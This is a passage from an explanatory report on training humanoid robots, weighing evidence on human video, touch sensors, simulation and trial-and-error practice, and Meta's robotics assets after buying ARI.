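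The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000, or about 0.095 per doubling, and showed no sign of levelling off. The scores include partial credit, such as 0.4 for just picking up the tongs, so 0.71 does not mean that the robot finished 71 per cent of its jobs. If each doubling kept adding as much, the robot would reach full marks at about 170,000 hours, though the last gains are usually the hardest.

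The prediction error followed L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but this must be a slip, because the formula would then give a negative squared error beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. With D in thousands of hours, the formula gives a sensible 0.024 for the model trained on the least data and 0.015 for the one trained on the most. Even then, the line would reach zero after a few million hours, so it has to flatten somewhere, but five models are too few to show where.

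This is the best evidence for Wang's claim, because only the amount of human video changed and a real robot improved. It does not show that developers can do without robot data, since every model also learned from teleoperated demonstrations. But Zheng and colleagues greatly reduced the amount needed by adding an intermediate stage with 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, made in matching scenes with matching cameras. The model could then learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones per object, folding a shirt 88 per cent of the time and unscrewing bottles 55 per cent of the time. Models that had skipped either the 20,000 hours or the matched recordings failed.

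The kind of recording mattered too. When Zheng and colleagues trained on wrist movements without finger movements, the robot did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too soon. Video in which software cannot follow the fingers is therefore probably much less useful per hour for training.

### Lower error without more success

XPENG Robotics' *IronMind* (2026) shows how far prediction error and success can diverge. XPENG, a Chinese carmaker that also builds humanoids, trained models on between 250 and 10,000 hours of data. Each total included the same recordings from other robots, and only the amount of human video varied. XPENG then trained every model on about 40,000 teleoperated episodes from its own humanoid, which would come to about 670 hours if each episode lasted a minute.

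The prediction error fell smoothly, by 0.058 for every tenfold increase in data, but the robot's success rate rose abruptly. On six tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, it was 5 per cent without any of this earlier training, never more than 11.7 per cent with up to 5,000 hours, and 55 per cent with 10,000 hours. That last doubling raised the success rate by 43 points while lowering the error by less than 0.02. Going from 250 to 5,000 hours had lowered the error by about 0.075 with almost no gain in success.

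XPENG's scoring may explain part of the jump but cannot explain all of it. A robot that completes four steps out of five still fails, so steady progress on each step can barely change the score for a long time and then raise it suddenly. But if each task had five equally hard steps, the success rate per step would still have had to rise from 65 to 89 per cent in one doubling. XPENG also seems to have trained only one model of each size, so the largest may have turned out unusually well by chance.

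Anyone who had stopped at 5,000 hours would have concluded that human video was nearly useless for these tasks. Wang's claim is therefore hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that the threshold is higher. It is also expensive to act on, because a falling error does little to predict when, or whether, the robot will start to succeed.

Two other results support this. XPENG also trained the policy to predict, as a world model does, what the scene would look like less than half a second later. The predicted hand movements improved, closing 53 per cent of the distance to the target instead of 41 per cent, but success on the real robot fell from 55 to 32 per cent. When XPENG described movements relative to the robot's torso instead of its camera, success with the same 10,000 hours was only 27 per cent, so the choice of coordinates mattered almost as much as thousands of hours of video.

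### Why a model may need robot data first

Physical Intelligence found a different kind of threshold, in the amount of robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues recorded 14 hours of people doing four jobs. Each job included something missing from the robot data for it. For example, robots had put eggs into cartons, but only people had sorted them by colour. The researchers then trained π0.5 further on an equal mix of these recordings and the most similar robot data.

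With the full model, the human recordings helped in all four jobs:

| Job | What was new | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | The rule | 57% | 78% |

The researchers then repeated the experiment with versions of the model first trained on less varied robot data. The human recordings didn't help when the model had been trained on none of the robot data or a quarter of its full variety, but they clearly helped at three quarters or more. On the dresser task, they didn't help until the model had been trained on more than half of the variety, and may have hurt performance before that.

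The likely reason is that a model trained on few tasks and rooms can predict movements well without separating the task from the body doing it. If its data shows only one robot putting eggs into one carton on one table, it can predict the next movement from details such as the angle of the grey gripper. A video of a human hand contains none of those details, so the easiest way to reduce the error on both kinds of data is to learn two unrelated skills. A model trained on thousands of combinations of tasks and rooms predicts better using features that hold across all of them, such as an egg being above an empty slot. A video of a human hand holding an egg above an empty slot shares that feature, so the model can treat it as another example of the same task.

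Kareer and colleagues found signs of this inside their models. A model with little robot experience represented human and robot examples quite differently, but the representations increasingly overlapped as it gained experience. More robot data improves the model's ability to "absorb human data", according to Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025). The gains began with robot data from only the two types of robot used in the tests, and data from other robots increased them further.

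This evidence suggests that recordings of people complement recordings of robots but can't replace them, so a company with little robot data would get little from its human recordings. Kareer and colleagues also could not reliably estimate how far a person's hand was open, so their model learned when to open and close the robot's gripper from robot data alone.

The human recordings mostly taught the robot what to do rather than how to do it. In the dresser job, mistakes such as putting a necklace in the wrong place fell from 62 to 23 per cent of attempts, while fumbles rose from 12 to 26 per cent, perhaps because the robot now got further into the task and had more chances to fumble. Egg sorting was the exception, where fumbles fell sharply and sorting mistakes hardly changed.

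The threshold probably doesn't apply to every training method. Zheng and colleagues gave their model human video before any robot data, and the video still helped. But they did part of the work of relating human data to robot data themselves, by converting human fingers into robot joints and matching the cameras, while Physical Intelligence deliberately left most of that work to the model. They also had about 1,500 times as much human video as Physical Intelligence. A developer may be able to replace varied robot data with careful engineering or a huge number of human recordings, but nobody has yet replaced it without one or the other.

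### When recordings of people make a robot worse

More human data can also make a robot perform worse. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EGOWAM*, collected 300 to 360 teleoperated demonstrations of each of three tasks on a pair of robot arms with grippers, then added about ten times as much data from people wearing Meta's Aria glasses in many places. With plain imitation learning, the robot was worse at putting a cup on a saucer and folding a T-shirt when trained on both kinds of data than when trained on robot data alone.

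The cup shows why, since people tended to hold it from the side while the gripper had to take it from the front. A policy trained to reproduce both movements sometimes attempted the human one, which the gripper could not carry out. The human recordings helped when a demonstrator copied the robot's viewpoint and grip. But the idea is attractive because people can be recorded cheaply as they go about ordinary life, and they can't do that while imitating a robot.

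Li and colleagues had more success when they trained their policy to predict how the scene would change as well as how the person or robot would move. A cup ends up on a saucer whichever way somebody holds it, so predictions about the scene can carry over between bodies even when the movements cannot. Predicting the future image pixel by pixel helped little. Predicting more abstract features of the image improved performance with new objects and scenes by up to four times, and predicting how points in the scene would move in three dimensions improved performance in familiar conditions by 20 to 30 per cent.

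A similar addition made XPENG's robot succeed less often, so the benefit seems to depend on details that researchers do not yet understand well. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot learned no new movements from people. It could fold a T-shirt in an unfamiliar room, but recordings of people folding shorts would not have taught it to fold them.

### An hour of a person against an hour of a robot

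The strong reading of Wang's claim needs human recordings to be better value than teleoperation, and the evidence for this is thinner. *HumanEgo* outperformed a different policy trained by teleoperation, but the advantage could have come from either the data or the design. In the cleanest but smallest comparison, Zhi Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by training their own policy on each kind for one task, putting a croissant on a plate. It succeeded 95 per cent of the time with human recordings and 65 per cent with teleoperation. The people recorded had moved more smoothly, paused less and covered more positions on the table in the same time.

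That is a real advantage, but it applies to short jobs for simple grippers. The method stops improving at a precision of about 1 cm, and it does much worse without the accurate hand tracking that Aria's multiple cameras provide. The tests also used only about half an hour of recordings of people handling bread or cups, so they don't show what happens after ten thousand hours.

Physical Intelligence's results were mixed. For the eggs and the dresser, human recordings were nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. For clearing the table, the model scored 65 per cent with robot data and 25 per cent with human data alone. Data from a different make of robot arm helped about as much as human data on that task, which fits the idea that human recordings work like data from another unfamiliar robot.

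The only direct comparison at larger scale did not run the models on a robot. In *HumanNet*, Deng and Zhou (2026) describe a collection of a million hours of video, filmed both from people's own viewpoints and from outside. They trained one model on 1,000 hours of its first-person video and another on 100 hours of robot data, and the two had similar prediction errors on robot tasks. At that ratio, human video is better value only if an hour of it costs less than a tenth as much as an hour of robot data. It may well, since much of the collection came from the web. But a model trained on 20,000 hours of robot data did better than both, and IronMind gives good reason not to treat low prediction error as success.

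Yi Wang and colleagues also warn in their survey of the field that many studies mix human video with robot data, so an improvement does not show that the human video caused it. Only experiments that change one factor at a time can show the cause, and there are few of them.

### What forty trials can show

Most of these percentages come from a few dozen attempts. If a robot succeeds in a fraction p of n independent attempts, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

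1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a robot succeeds in 70 per cent of 40 trials, the margin of error is 14 points either way, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 56 to 84 per cent. Comparing two robots is harder because both results are uncertain. If a second robot succeeded in 55 per cent of 40 trials, the margin of error on the difference would be 21 points, so the 15-point gap could be luck. A laboratory would need nearly 400 trials of each robot to distinguish a 60 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one with reasonable confidence.

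The same calculation sorts the results above into firm and doubtful ones:

| Comparison | Trials of each | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IronMind*: 10,000 hours against the best smaller model | 60 | 43 points | ±15 |
| *IronMind*: without and with scene prediction | 60 | 23 points | ±17 |
| Zhi Wang and colleagues: same policy, people against teleoperation | 40 | 30 points | ±16 |
| Zhi Wang and colleagues: 8 minutes of people against 30 of teleoperation | 40 | 5 points | ±22 |
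| Kareer and colleagues: spice rack | 20 to 40 | 39 points | ±20 to 29 |
| Kareer and colleagues: dresser | 20 to 40 | 25 points | ±21 to 29 |

Zhi Wang and colleagues concluded from the 8-minute comparison that human video cuts collection time by a factor of 3.75. The two policies succeeded 23 and 21 times, so they may well be about equally good. That would still be impressive, but the exact factor means very little.

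The dresser result is borderline by itself, but it is more believable because results improved on all four of Physical Intelligence's jobs and the gains grew with the variety of robot data. The error bars in that study show one standard error, so doubling them gives roughly the usual 95 per cent range.

*EGOWAM* used 20 trials per method in each setting, so the margin of error on the difference between two methods can reach 31 points for a single task, or about 18 when the three tasks are pooled. Zheng and colleagues normally ran about 20 trials per task, or about 100 for each model. That is plenty to distinguish a score of 0.30 from 0.71, but not enough to be sure that any single doubling helped.

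These margins cover only chance variation between trials. They don't account for the researchers' choice of tasks or for variation in training, where the same data can produce a better or worse policy on a second run. The studies are also less independent of one another than they look. Danfei Xu co-wrote *EgoScale*, *EGOWAM* and Physical Intelligence's study, and Furong Huang co-wrote *EgoScale* and *HumanEgo*. Neither worked for ARI, but much of the evidence for human video comes from a small circle of researchers who believe in it.

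### The case for robots and simulators

Other roboticists expect the decisive improvements to come from something besides recordings of people. Sergey Levine, a co-author of Physical Intelligence's study, told the podcast Automated that the next phase depends on collecting the right real-world data and on systems that improve through deployment. On this view, the most useful recordings are of the robot's own mistakes at work. A person loading a dishwasher doesn't show a robot what to do when its gripper slips, and video doesn't record how hard the person squeezes.

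In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder predicts that robots will follow the path of language models. Those models first learned to imitate enormous amounts of text, which made them fluent but confidently wrong. Reinforcement learning then made them more reliable by rewarding correct answers instead of plausible ones. Vedder thinks today's robot models are stuck in the imitation stage. When a robot goes wrong, developers have people correct it and add the corrections to the training data, but Vedder thinks it is hopeless to repeat this for every new task.

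Vedder's remedy is to copy real situations into a conventional physics simulator, let the robot practise there by trial and error, and return the improved policy to the real world. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes a version of this that uses world models to generate the surroundings. World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in simulation worked directly on a range of real robots and tasks. The company builds these world models, so it has as much reason to favour simulation as Meta has to favour glasses.

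Vedder disagrees with Wang less than this may suggest. He thinks the main obstacle to the imitation stage is that robots have nothing like the web to learn from. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots in basic tasks without further training, and he attributes this to its training data, which included both first-person human recordings and teleoperation. He also argues that web text was so useful because nearly every page added something new. By the same reasoning, recordings from thousands of homes and workshops would be more useful than another year of teleoperation in one laboratory. But Vedder denies that imitation, whether from human or robot data, will make robots reliable enough.

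The whole-body controllers from Wang's university group support him on this point, since they learned to balance through trial and error in simulation, with recordings of people as a guide. Hands are harder to train this way, because a simulator can reproduce a robot's own joints quite accurately but models poorly the friction between two playing cards or the way a damp shirt folds. Developers most want recordings of people for jobs like these, but a robot that has only watched is also most likely to fumble them.

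## Touch sensing and learning by trial

Video of people does not record how hard they squeeze or show the mistakes a robot would make. Developers can fill these gaps with touch sensors and by letting the robot practice. Pinto worked on both for years before the sale, so Meta acquired that experience with ARI's team.

### Brooks's case against video

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that today's humanoids will not become good with their hands by watching people. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids. But he started building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and later sold thousands of robots that he counts as humanoids through Rethink Robotics.

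Brooks argues that developers are promising a machine that can take over a person's manual job without changes to the job, and that this requires hands about as capable as a person's. That is true of the boldest promises, such as Tesla's talk of $30 trillion in revenue. But a clumsier robot could still be worth buying if enough of its work were easy, and most robots in use today have only a two-fingered gripper or a suction cup.

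He then argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all succeeded by learning from huge amounts of data, relied on data that engineers had first put into a suitable form. Speech systems cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split them into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep speech intelligible. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same patterns throughout the picture, somewhat as cells in a cat's brain do. Writing already divides language into reusable pieces. Nobody has a comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch.

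Brooks bases this argument on three examples, and the one about images is weaker now because many newer image models do well without most of that built-in structure. His point about recording is more convincing, because almost any camera produces pictures that any image model can use, while touch sensors vary so much that data from one may be of little use with another.

His evidence that people need touch includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she drops matches, fumbles to turn one round and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 of the relevant touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

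The woman could still feel the rest of her fingers and the forces in her muscles, so a robot with only cameras is worse off than she was. But she did light the match, and with a month's practice she might have become much faster. The videos are good evidence that touch helps a great deal, but weaker evidence that dexterity is impossible without it.

Brooks mainly criticizes Figure and Tesla, which have said they are training humanoids on video of people. His objection applies to Wang's premise only if "human experience" means video. In his February talk, Pinto called for robots to have a sense of touch, and his group had already recorded people wearing a glove that measures force. Brooks praises university work of this kind, including an MIT device that holds a robot hand about 10 cm from the wearer's own and lets the wearer feel resistance at its joints.

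Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, but his premises don't support a date. If the obstacle is missing touch data, the wait depends on how quickly somebody can collect it.

### How a magnetic skin measures force

Meta AI worked with Carnegie Mellon on ReSkin, a soft magnetic skin for robots that could collect such data. Pinto was not an author of the paper, *ReSkin* (Bhirangi, Hellebrekers and colleagues, 2021), but he had worked on robot grasping with one of its authors, Abhinav Gupta. Its lead author, Raunaq Bhirangi, later improved the design with Pinto at NYU.

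ReSkin is a sheet of silicone full of magnetic particles. It lies on a circuit board with five magnetometers, chips that each measure the magnetic field in three directions. The whole sensor is 2 to 3 mm thick and costs less than $30. Pressing the silicone moves the particles closer to the chips, which changes the field they measure. Even a small movement can have a large effect, because the field of a small magnet weakens with roughly the cube of the distance. Moving a small magnet from 10 mm to 9 mm away raises the reading by about 37 per cent.

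The skin behaves like a spring, so the amount of squashing indicates the force. If it takes 2 newtons to compress the skin by 1 mm, a reading that corresponds to 1 mm means 2 newtons. But a light press directly above one chip can produce the same reading there as a harder press to one side, so the software has to combine all the readings:

(x, y, F) = f(ΔB₁, …, ΔB₁₅)

The ΔB terms are the changes in the 15 field readings, x and y give the position of the contact, and F is the force. The function f is a small neural network. To train it, Bhirangi and colleagues had a robot press the skin thousands of times at known positions, using a tip with a force gauge inside.

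Silicone softens with use. If compressing the skin by 1 mm takes 2 newtons when it is fresh but only 1.5 newtons later, a network trained on fresh skin will still estimate 2 newtons, a third too much. Bhirangi and colleagues found that their network overestimated forces after 45,000 presses and attributed this to softening.

Replacing the skin caused more trouble, because a network trained on one skin located contacts correctly on another only 25 per cent of the time. Training on 15 skins raised this to 84 per cent, and a short calibration with 390 presses on the new skin raised it to 87 per cent.

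### What touch adds to a robot's skill

*AnySkin* (Bhirangi, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Pinto and a Meta researcher, describes a way to make the skins more alike. The group used finer particles, which do not sink while the silicone sets, and magnetised the skin afterwards. They also shaped it to slip over a fingertip like a phone case. First-time users took 12 seconds on average to replace it, compared with 82 seconds for a glued ReSkin.

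In *eFlesh* (Pattabiraman, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Pinto's group replaced the silicone with a springy plastic lattice that holds ordinary magnets. A hobbyist's 3D printer can make it in the shape of a fingertip, an arm sleeve or a foot. For a 4 cm square block, the typical error was 0.5 mm in position, 0.27 newtons in pressing force (about the weight of 28 grams) and 0.12 newtons in sideways force (about 12 grams). Sideways force is especially useful because it can reveal that an object is starting to slip. A Stretch robot with eFlesh on its gripper was 95 per cent accurate at detecting when somebody was pulling an unfamiliar object from its grasp.

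Both groups trained policies from teleoperated demonstrations, with and without touch, and ran each version 30 times per task on a robot arm:

| Sensor and task | Cameras only | Cameras and touch | After replacing the skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnySkin: plug | 5 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| AnySkin: USB cable | 5 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| AnySkin: swiping a card | 6 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
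| eFlesh: plug | 14 of 30 | 28 of 30 | not tested |
| eFlesh: USB cable | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 | not tested |
| eFlesh: swiping a card | 19 of 30 | 27 of 30 | not tested |
| eFlesh: wiping a whiteboard | 17 of 30 | 29 of 30 | not tested |

For the plug, touch added about 50 percentage points in each study, with a margin of error of about 20. With cameras only, the eFlesh robot tended to push down as soon as the plug touched the power strip, whether or not the prongs were over the holes. With touch, it moved the plug around until the forces suggested that the prongs were aligned, then pushed. The policy learned this search from 48 demonstrations. Pattabiraman and colleagues deliberately disturbed the arm's movements during the demonstrations to make the data more varied.

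The higher scores do not prove that eFlesh is the better sensor. In the eFlesh test, the power strip was fixed to the table, while the AnySkin robot had to find sockets in positions absent from its demonstrations. This difference probably explains why cameras alone also did much better in the eFlesh test.

When the robot's AnySkin was replaced with a new one, its success rate at plug insertion fell by 13 percentage points, which Bhirangi and colleagues described as a 13 per cent reduction. The drop was a fifth of the successes, though a difference that small could be chance. With the USB cable, successes fell by nearly half, so replacing the skin is still a practical problem.

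These results also weaken Brooks's claim about preparing the data. The policies used the magnetic readings without first converting them into forces or imitating human nerves, and benefited from them with fewer than 100 demonstrations per task. But the robot started each attempt with the object already in its gripper and did one short job, which is much easier than finding a match in a box, picking it up and turning it round.

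### Recording how hard a person squeezes

Teleoperation is an awkward way to teach touch because the operator usually has to judge by eye how hard the robot is gripping. In *Feel the Force* (Adeniji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Pinto's group, a person instead wore a glove with an AnySkin-style sensor under the thumb to measure force, while two fixed cameras recorded the hand. The robot had a matching sensor on one side of its gripper. The training data contained no robot demonstrations.

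The policy predicts where the hand should go and how hard it should squeeze. A simple control loop then adjusts the gripper:

Δg = k(F_target − F_measured)

Here Δg is how much further the gripper closes, and k sets the size of the adjustment. If the target is 2 newtons and the sensor measures 1.2, the gripper closes slightly and the sensor measures again. Copying the distance between a person's fingers would not work as well, because a thumb and a rubber pad compress by different amounts under the same force.

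After 30 human demonstrations of each of five tasks, the robot succeeded in 58 of 75 attempts. It put an egg in a pot without crushing it in 13 of 15 attempts. With the same recordings but a gripper that could only open or close fully, it succeeded 11 times, all on the task with a bottle cap. It never succeeded when it copied the distance between the fingers.

A closely related method trained on 30 teleoperated demonstrations per task, also with force targets, succeeded only 21 times. Adeniji and colleagues suggest that the force signals from teleoperation were less reliable. Each method had the same number of demonstrations, so the result is good evidence for Wang's preference for human data, at least for delicate gripping.

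*Feel the Force* also reports a simple test in which the policy did not receive the force readings. The robot still lifted and held a soft piece of bread in all ten attempts. The policy could choose a suitable force from the scene, and the control loop still used the readings to help the gripper apply it. Brooks criticises robot learning for mapping each sensation directly to an action. He suggests that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, and *Feel the Force* is a modest step towards that approach.

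The method needs carefully calibrated cameras in fixed positions, so people cannot yet use it while they cook at home. It also records the strength of a force but not its direction. Later work removes some of the equipment. *GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) combines a force-sensing glove with a head-mounted camera and transfers the skill to a robot hand that has no touch sensors. Software estimates the robot's fingertip forces in newtons, the same unit the glove uses.

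*FEEL (Force-Enhanced Egocentric Learning)* (2026) pairs first-person video with readings from force-sensing gloves and trains a network to predict each hand's force from the video. If the predictions were accurate enough, developers could add estimated forces to the huge amount of video they already have. So far, *FEEL* uses the predictions to help computers recognise actions and contacts, which is easier than controlling a robot.

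### A cheaper robot hand

Most of these experiments used two-fingered grippers. Pinto's group also designed RUKA, a five-fingered hand that other laboratories can 3D-print and assemble for less than $1,300. Motors in the forearm pull cords that work like tendons, which keeps the hand about the size of a person's. The original version had 11 motors and could not spread its fingers or bend at the wrist.

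In *Ruka-v2*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) added both movements and kept the cost of materials under $1,500. They also gave the hand soft eFlesh fingertips, which can hold touch sensors. When people teleoperated both versions on three tasks, the new hand cut completion time by 51 per cent and raised the success rate by 21 per cent. A wrist is useful in cupboards and other places with little room to turn the whole arm.

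Unitree's five-fingered hand costs about $25,000, and the long-established Shadow Hand costs more than $100,000. Comparing these selling prices with the cost of RUKA's parts is somewhat unfair, but a laboratory could still build ten RUKAs for less than the price of one Unitree hand. It could also print replacement parts when something broke.

Durability is a weaker point. Liu and colleagues list more than five hours of operation for Ruka-v2, while a factory shift lasts about eight. Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. RUKA makes research much cheaper, but it has not yet been shown to meet that standard.

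### What "self-learning" could mean

The "self-learning" that Meta expected from ARI's team could mean that a robot labels its own attempts. The robot tries an action, its sensors show whether it succeeded, and a network learns to predict p(success | image, action), the probability that an action will succeed given what the camera sees. It could also mean reinforcement learning, on a real robot or in simulation.

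Pinto's early grasping experiments relied on such labels. For *Supersizing Self-supervision* (Pinto and Gupta, 2015), he used Baxter, a two-armed robot from Brooks's company Rethink Robotics. The robot chose a random point and angle on a table full of objects, closed its gripper and lifted. A force sensor in the gripper showed whether it was holding anything. After people switched the robot on and set out the objects, it worked for eight to ten hours a day. Over 700 hours it made 50,567 attempts, about one every 50 seconds.

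Random grasps succeeded 8 per cent of the time. A network trained on them estimated the chance of success at 18 angles for each small patch of the picture. When the network guided the robot, 38 per cent of grasps succeeded. The failures also became more useful, because they showed places that looked graspable but weren't. The trained robot picked up unfamiliar objects 66 per cent of the time.

The robot was learning only where to close its gripper and at what angle. To learn a longer task, a robot has to work out which of many earlier movements caused the result. Reinforcement learning provides a way to do this, but it often requires far more attempts. QT-Opt, an early large-scale reinforcement learning system, used more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). At Baxter's pace, one robot would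 need about 8,000 hours to make that many grasps.

Simulation avoids the wait and works well for balance, as Wang's controllers show, but touch is harder to simulate. Bhirangi and colleagues note that researchers usually simplify the sensor, which discards much of the tactile information and limits the robot to less precise tasks. Together, ARI's founders have experience with all these approaches, so Meta may well have meant more than one.

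### Practising on espresso and laundry

Physical Intelligence has greatly reduced the number of attempts needed to learn a job by starting with a capable policy. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained a vision-language-action model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then let it practise particular jobs on a pair of fixed arms with grippers. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes took over by remote control to correct a mistake.

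The reward subtracts one point for every step until the job is done, and a large number of points if it fails. A second network estimates V, the total still to come, so for an attempt that is going well, V is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. The method then calculates the advantage of what the robot did:

A = (rewards since then) + V_now − V_then

Suppose the robot is making espresso and the second network estimates that 3,000 steps remain, about a minute's work at 50 steps a second. Ten seconds later, after 500 more steps, it estimates that 2,200 remain. The advantage is −500 − 2,200 + 3,000, or 300, so the robot is six seconds ahead of expectations. If the robot had fumbled the coffee and the network estimated that 3,300 steps remained, the advantage would be −800, or 16 seconds behind.

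Training labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, except that the expert's corrections are always labeled positive. The policy learns to produce both kinds of action, but when the robot is working, its instructions always include "positive". The robot can therefore learn from bad attempts without repeating them, whereas plain imitation would either copy the mistakes or discard them.

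Practice more than doubled the robot's hourly output on espresso and difficult laundry and roughly halved its failure rate. Its success rate exceeded 90 per cent on espresso and simple laundry, and was around 90 per cent on folding and labelling boxes. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Two rounds of 300 attempts on T-shirts and shorts, without expert corrections, increased output by 50 per cent.

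Boxes took more work, with two rounds of 960 attempts each, or 320 robot-hours if every attempt lasted the full ten minutes the tests allowed. Output fell after the first round before doubling after the second, so a company that tried this on a new job might have to pay for a lot of practice before knowing whether it would help.

The robot had three cameras and measured the positions of its joints and grippers, but it had no touch sensors. It still pressed ground coffee into a filter and locked the filter into the machine. It may have had indirect information about force, because a gripper that stops short of its target position has probably met something. The result is the best practical reply to Brooks, since it shows that a robot can do commercially useful handling without anything like human touch. It is a weaker reply to his claim about learning from video, because the robot learned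 from its own attempts and from demonstrations on robots.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still had to label the results, correct mistakes and reset the scene. The robots were therefore only partly teaching themselves. The company's later π0.7 model often needed no extra training for a particular task, so developers may not have to repeat this practice for every job.

### A plug behind the refrigerator

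Suppose a robot has to reach behind a refrigerator to plug it in and can't see the socket. Its record of the socket's position is accurate to within 1 cm in each direction, but the prongs fit only if they are within half a millimetre. That leaves about 400 positions to try. If the plug could also be turned up to 10 degrees too far either way, and has to be within 2 degrees, there are about 2,000 combinations. Trying them all at one a second would take 33 minutes.

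Touch could shorten the search a lot. The robot could slide the plug lightly across the socket in lines 1 mm apart and wait for a prong to catch on the edge of a hole. Covering the socket this way takes 20 strokes for each angle instead of 400 separate pokes. A sensor like eFlesh should detect the catch. If the prongs stick out 3 cm beyond the robot's fingertips and catch with a sideways force of 1 newton, the plug twists in the robot's grip. Across a fingertip 2 cm wide, that twist produces opposing forces of about 1.5 newtons, well above eFlesh's typical error.

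Four cameras recorded every attempt in the AnySkin and eFlesh experiments, so they did not test a hidden socket. Even with the cameras, the eFlesh robot's most common mistake with the plug was pushing when the prongs were at the hole for the earth pin, which would be harder to avoid in the dark.

Video of people would help the robot reach behind the refrigerator but not with the last centimetre, because the hand and the appliance hide the contact from the camera. A force-sensing glove could record how a person searches by feel. However, *Feel the Force* depends on cameras that can see the hand and the object, and it discards the force's direction, which the robot needs in order to know which way to move.

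Practice suits this job unusually well because the robot can check whether the refrigerator has power, so nobody has to label the attempts, and it can reset the task by pulling the plug out. With a touch sensor, it can stop pushing before it bends a prong. Six hundred attempts at a minute each would take ten hours. The robot would still need demonstrations first, because random movements would almost never find the socket. Demonstrations with touch sensing, followed by practice that the robot checks itself, look like the most promising combination, though the evidence comes from separate experiments on easier tasks.

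Meta might want the same skill for the crowded cables in its data centres, but magnetic fields there could interfere with magnetic sensors. Phones and scissors affect eFlesh's readings less than compressing it by 1 mm does, but Pattabiraman and colleagues warn that the fields around servers may be stronger. A touch sensor that uses a small camera to image a soft gel would avoid the problem. When Bhirangi and colleagues tried one called DIGIT, which Meta's researchers had supplied, their robot inserted the plug in only 7 of 30 attempts.

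## What Meta adds: models, glasses, hardware and money

Wang's last premise is that Meta has the key components for training a general-purpose humanoid. He did not name them in the lines reporters quoted. Based on what Meta owns, the most likely candidates are a robot hardware team, a world model called V-JEPA 2, the Muse family of AI models, smart glasses and a lot of money. A component helps ARI's team only if robots can use it and the team has access to it. To justify selling the company, it must also be something an independent ARI could not have got elsewhere.

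### The robot team

In February 2025 Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that the company was creating a robotics group inside Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and smart glasses. The group would work on consumer humanoids for household tasks, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Looks To Develop AI-Powered Humanoid Robots*. Marc Whitten, a former chief executive of the self-driving car company Cruise, confirmed to GeekWire that he would lead it. He had also run Amazon's entertainment devices and been a founding engineer of Microsoft's Xbox. His background is good for turning a robot into a product, but Meta still needed people who could train the robot's policies.

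Li-Chen Miller, who had run Meta's smart-glasses portfolio, became the group's first product manager, according to Briefly's *Meta taps a new leader as it gets serious about robotics*, a digest of a Business Insider story. By September 2025 the press was calling the team Meta Robotics Studio. Jian Zhang, Apple's lead AI researcher for robotics, joined it on 2 September, according to MacRumors' *Apple Loses Robotics AI Researcher to Meta* (2025), which cites Bloomberg.

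Reports differ on whether the Studio belongs to Reality Labs or to MSL, but the evidence favours Reality Labs. heise online's *This time also a robot expert* reported that Zhang, unlike earlier recruits from Apple, was going to the Studio and not to MSL. When Meta bought ARI, Bloomberg reported that the staff would join MSL and work closely with the Studio, which suggests that the two are separate. Bosworth, who runs Reality Labs, is also still the executive who explains the humanoid project to staff. However, Meta could have moved the Studio since May without announcing it.

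The two units do work together, which may explain the confusion. In 2025 MSL was helping the robotics group build a world model for controlling dexterous hands, according to Particle.news' *Meta Confirms Humanoid Robotics Bet, Reveals ‘Metabot’ and Software‑First Platform*. Bosworth considered software the bottleneck, and the model was meant to make up for missing sensor data.

It is less clear who runs the Studio now. Whitten is the last person publicly identified as its head. By the autumn of 2026 Miller was Meta's vice president of product for robotics, a senior post that may not be the top one.

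ARI's team is therefore in the same division as the developers of Meta's main AI models, while the robots belong to another division. Meta hired the team partly for whole-body control, where time on a real robot matters a lot, so the value of the Studio depends on how close the promised cooperation is.

### What the money can buy

Bosworth called humanoids Meta's next "AR size bet" (AR is augmented reality) and said he had started the effort at Mark Zuckerberg's direction. Heath, in *Humanoid robots are Meta’s next ‘AR-size bet’*, took this to mean billions of dollars. Reality Labs as a whole lost about $17.7 billion in 2024, mostly on headsets and glasses, so Meta has shown it will fund a hardware project for years without a profit.

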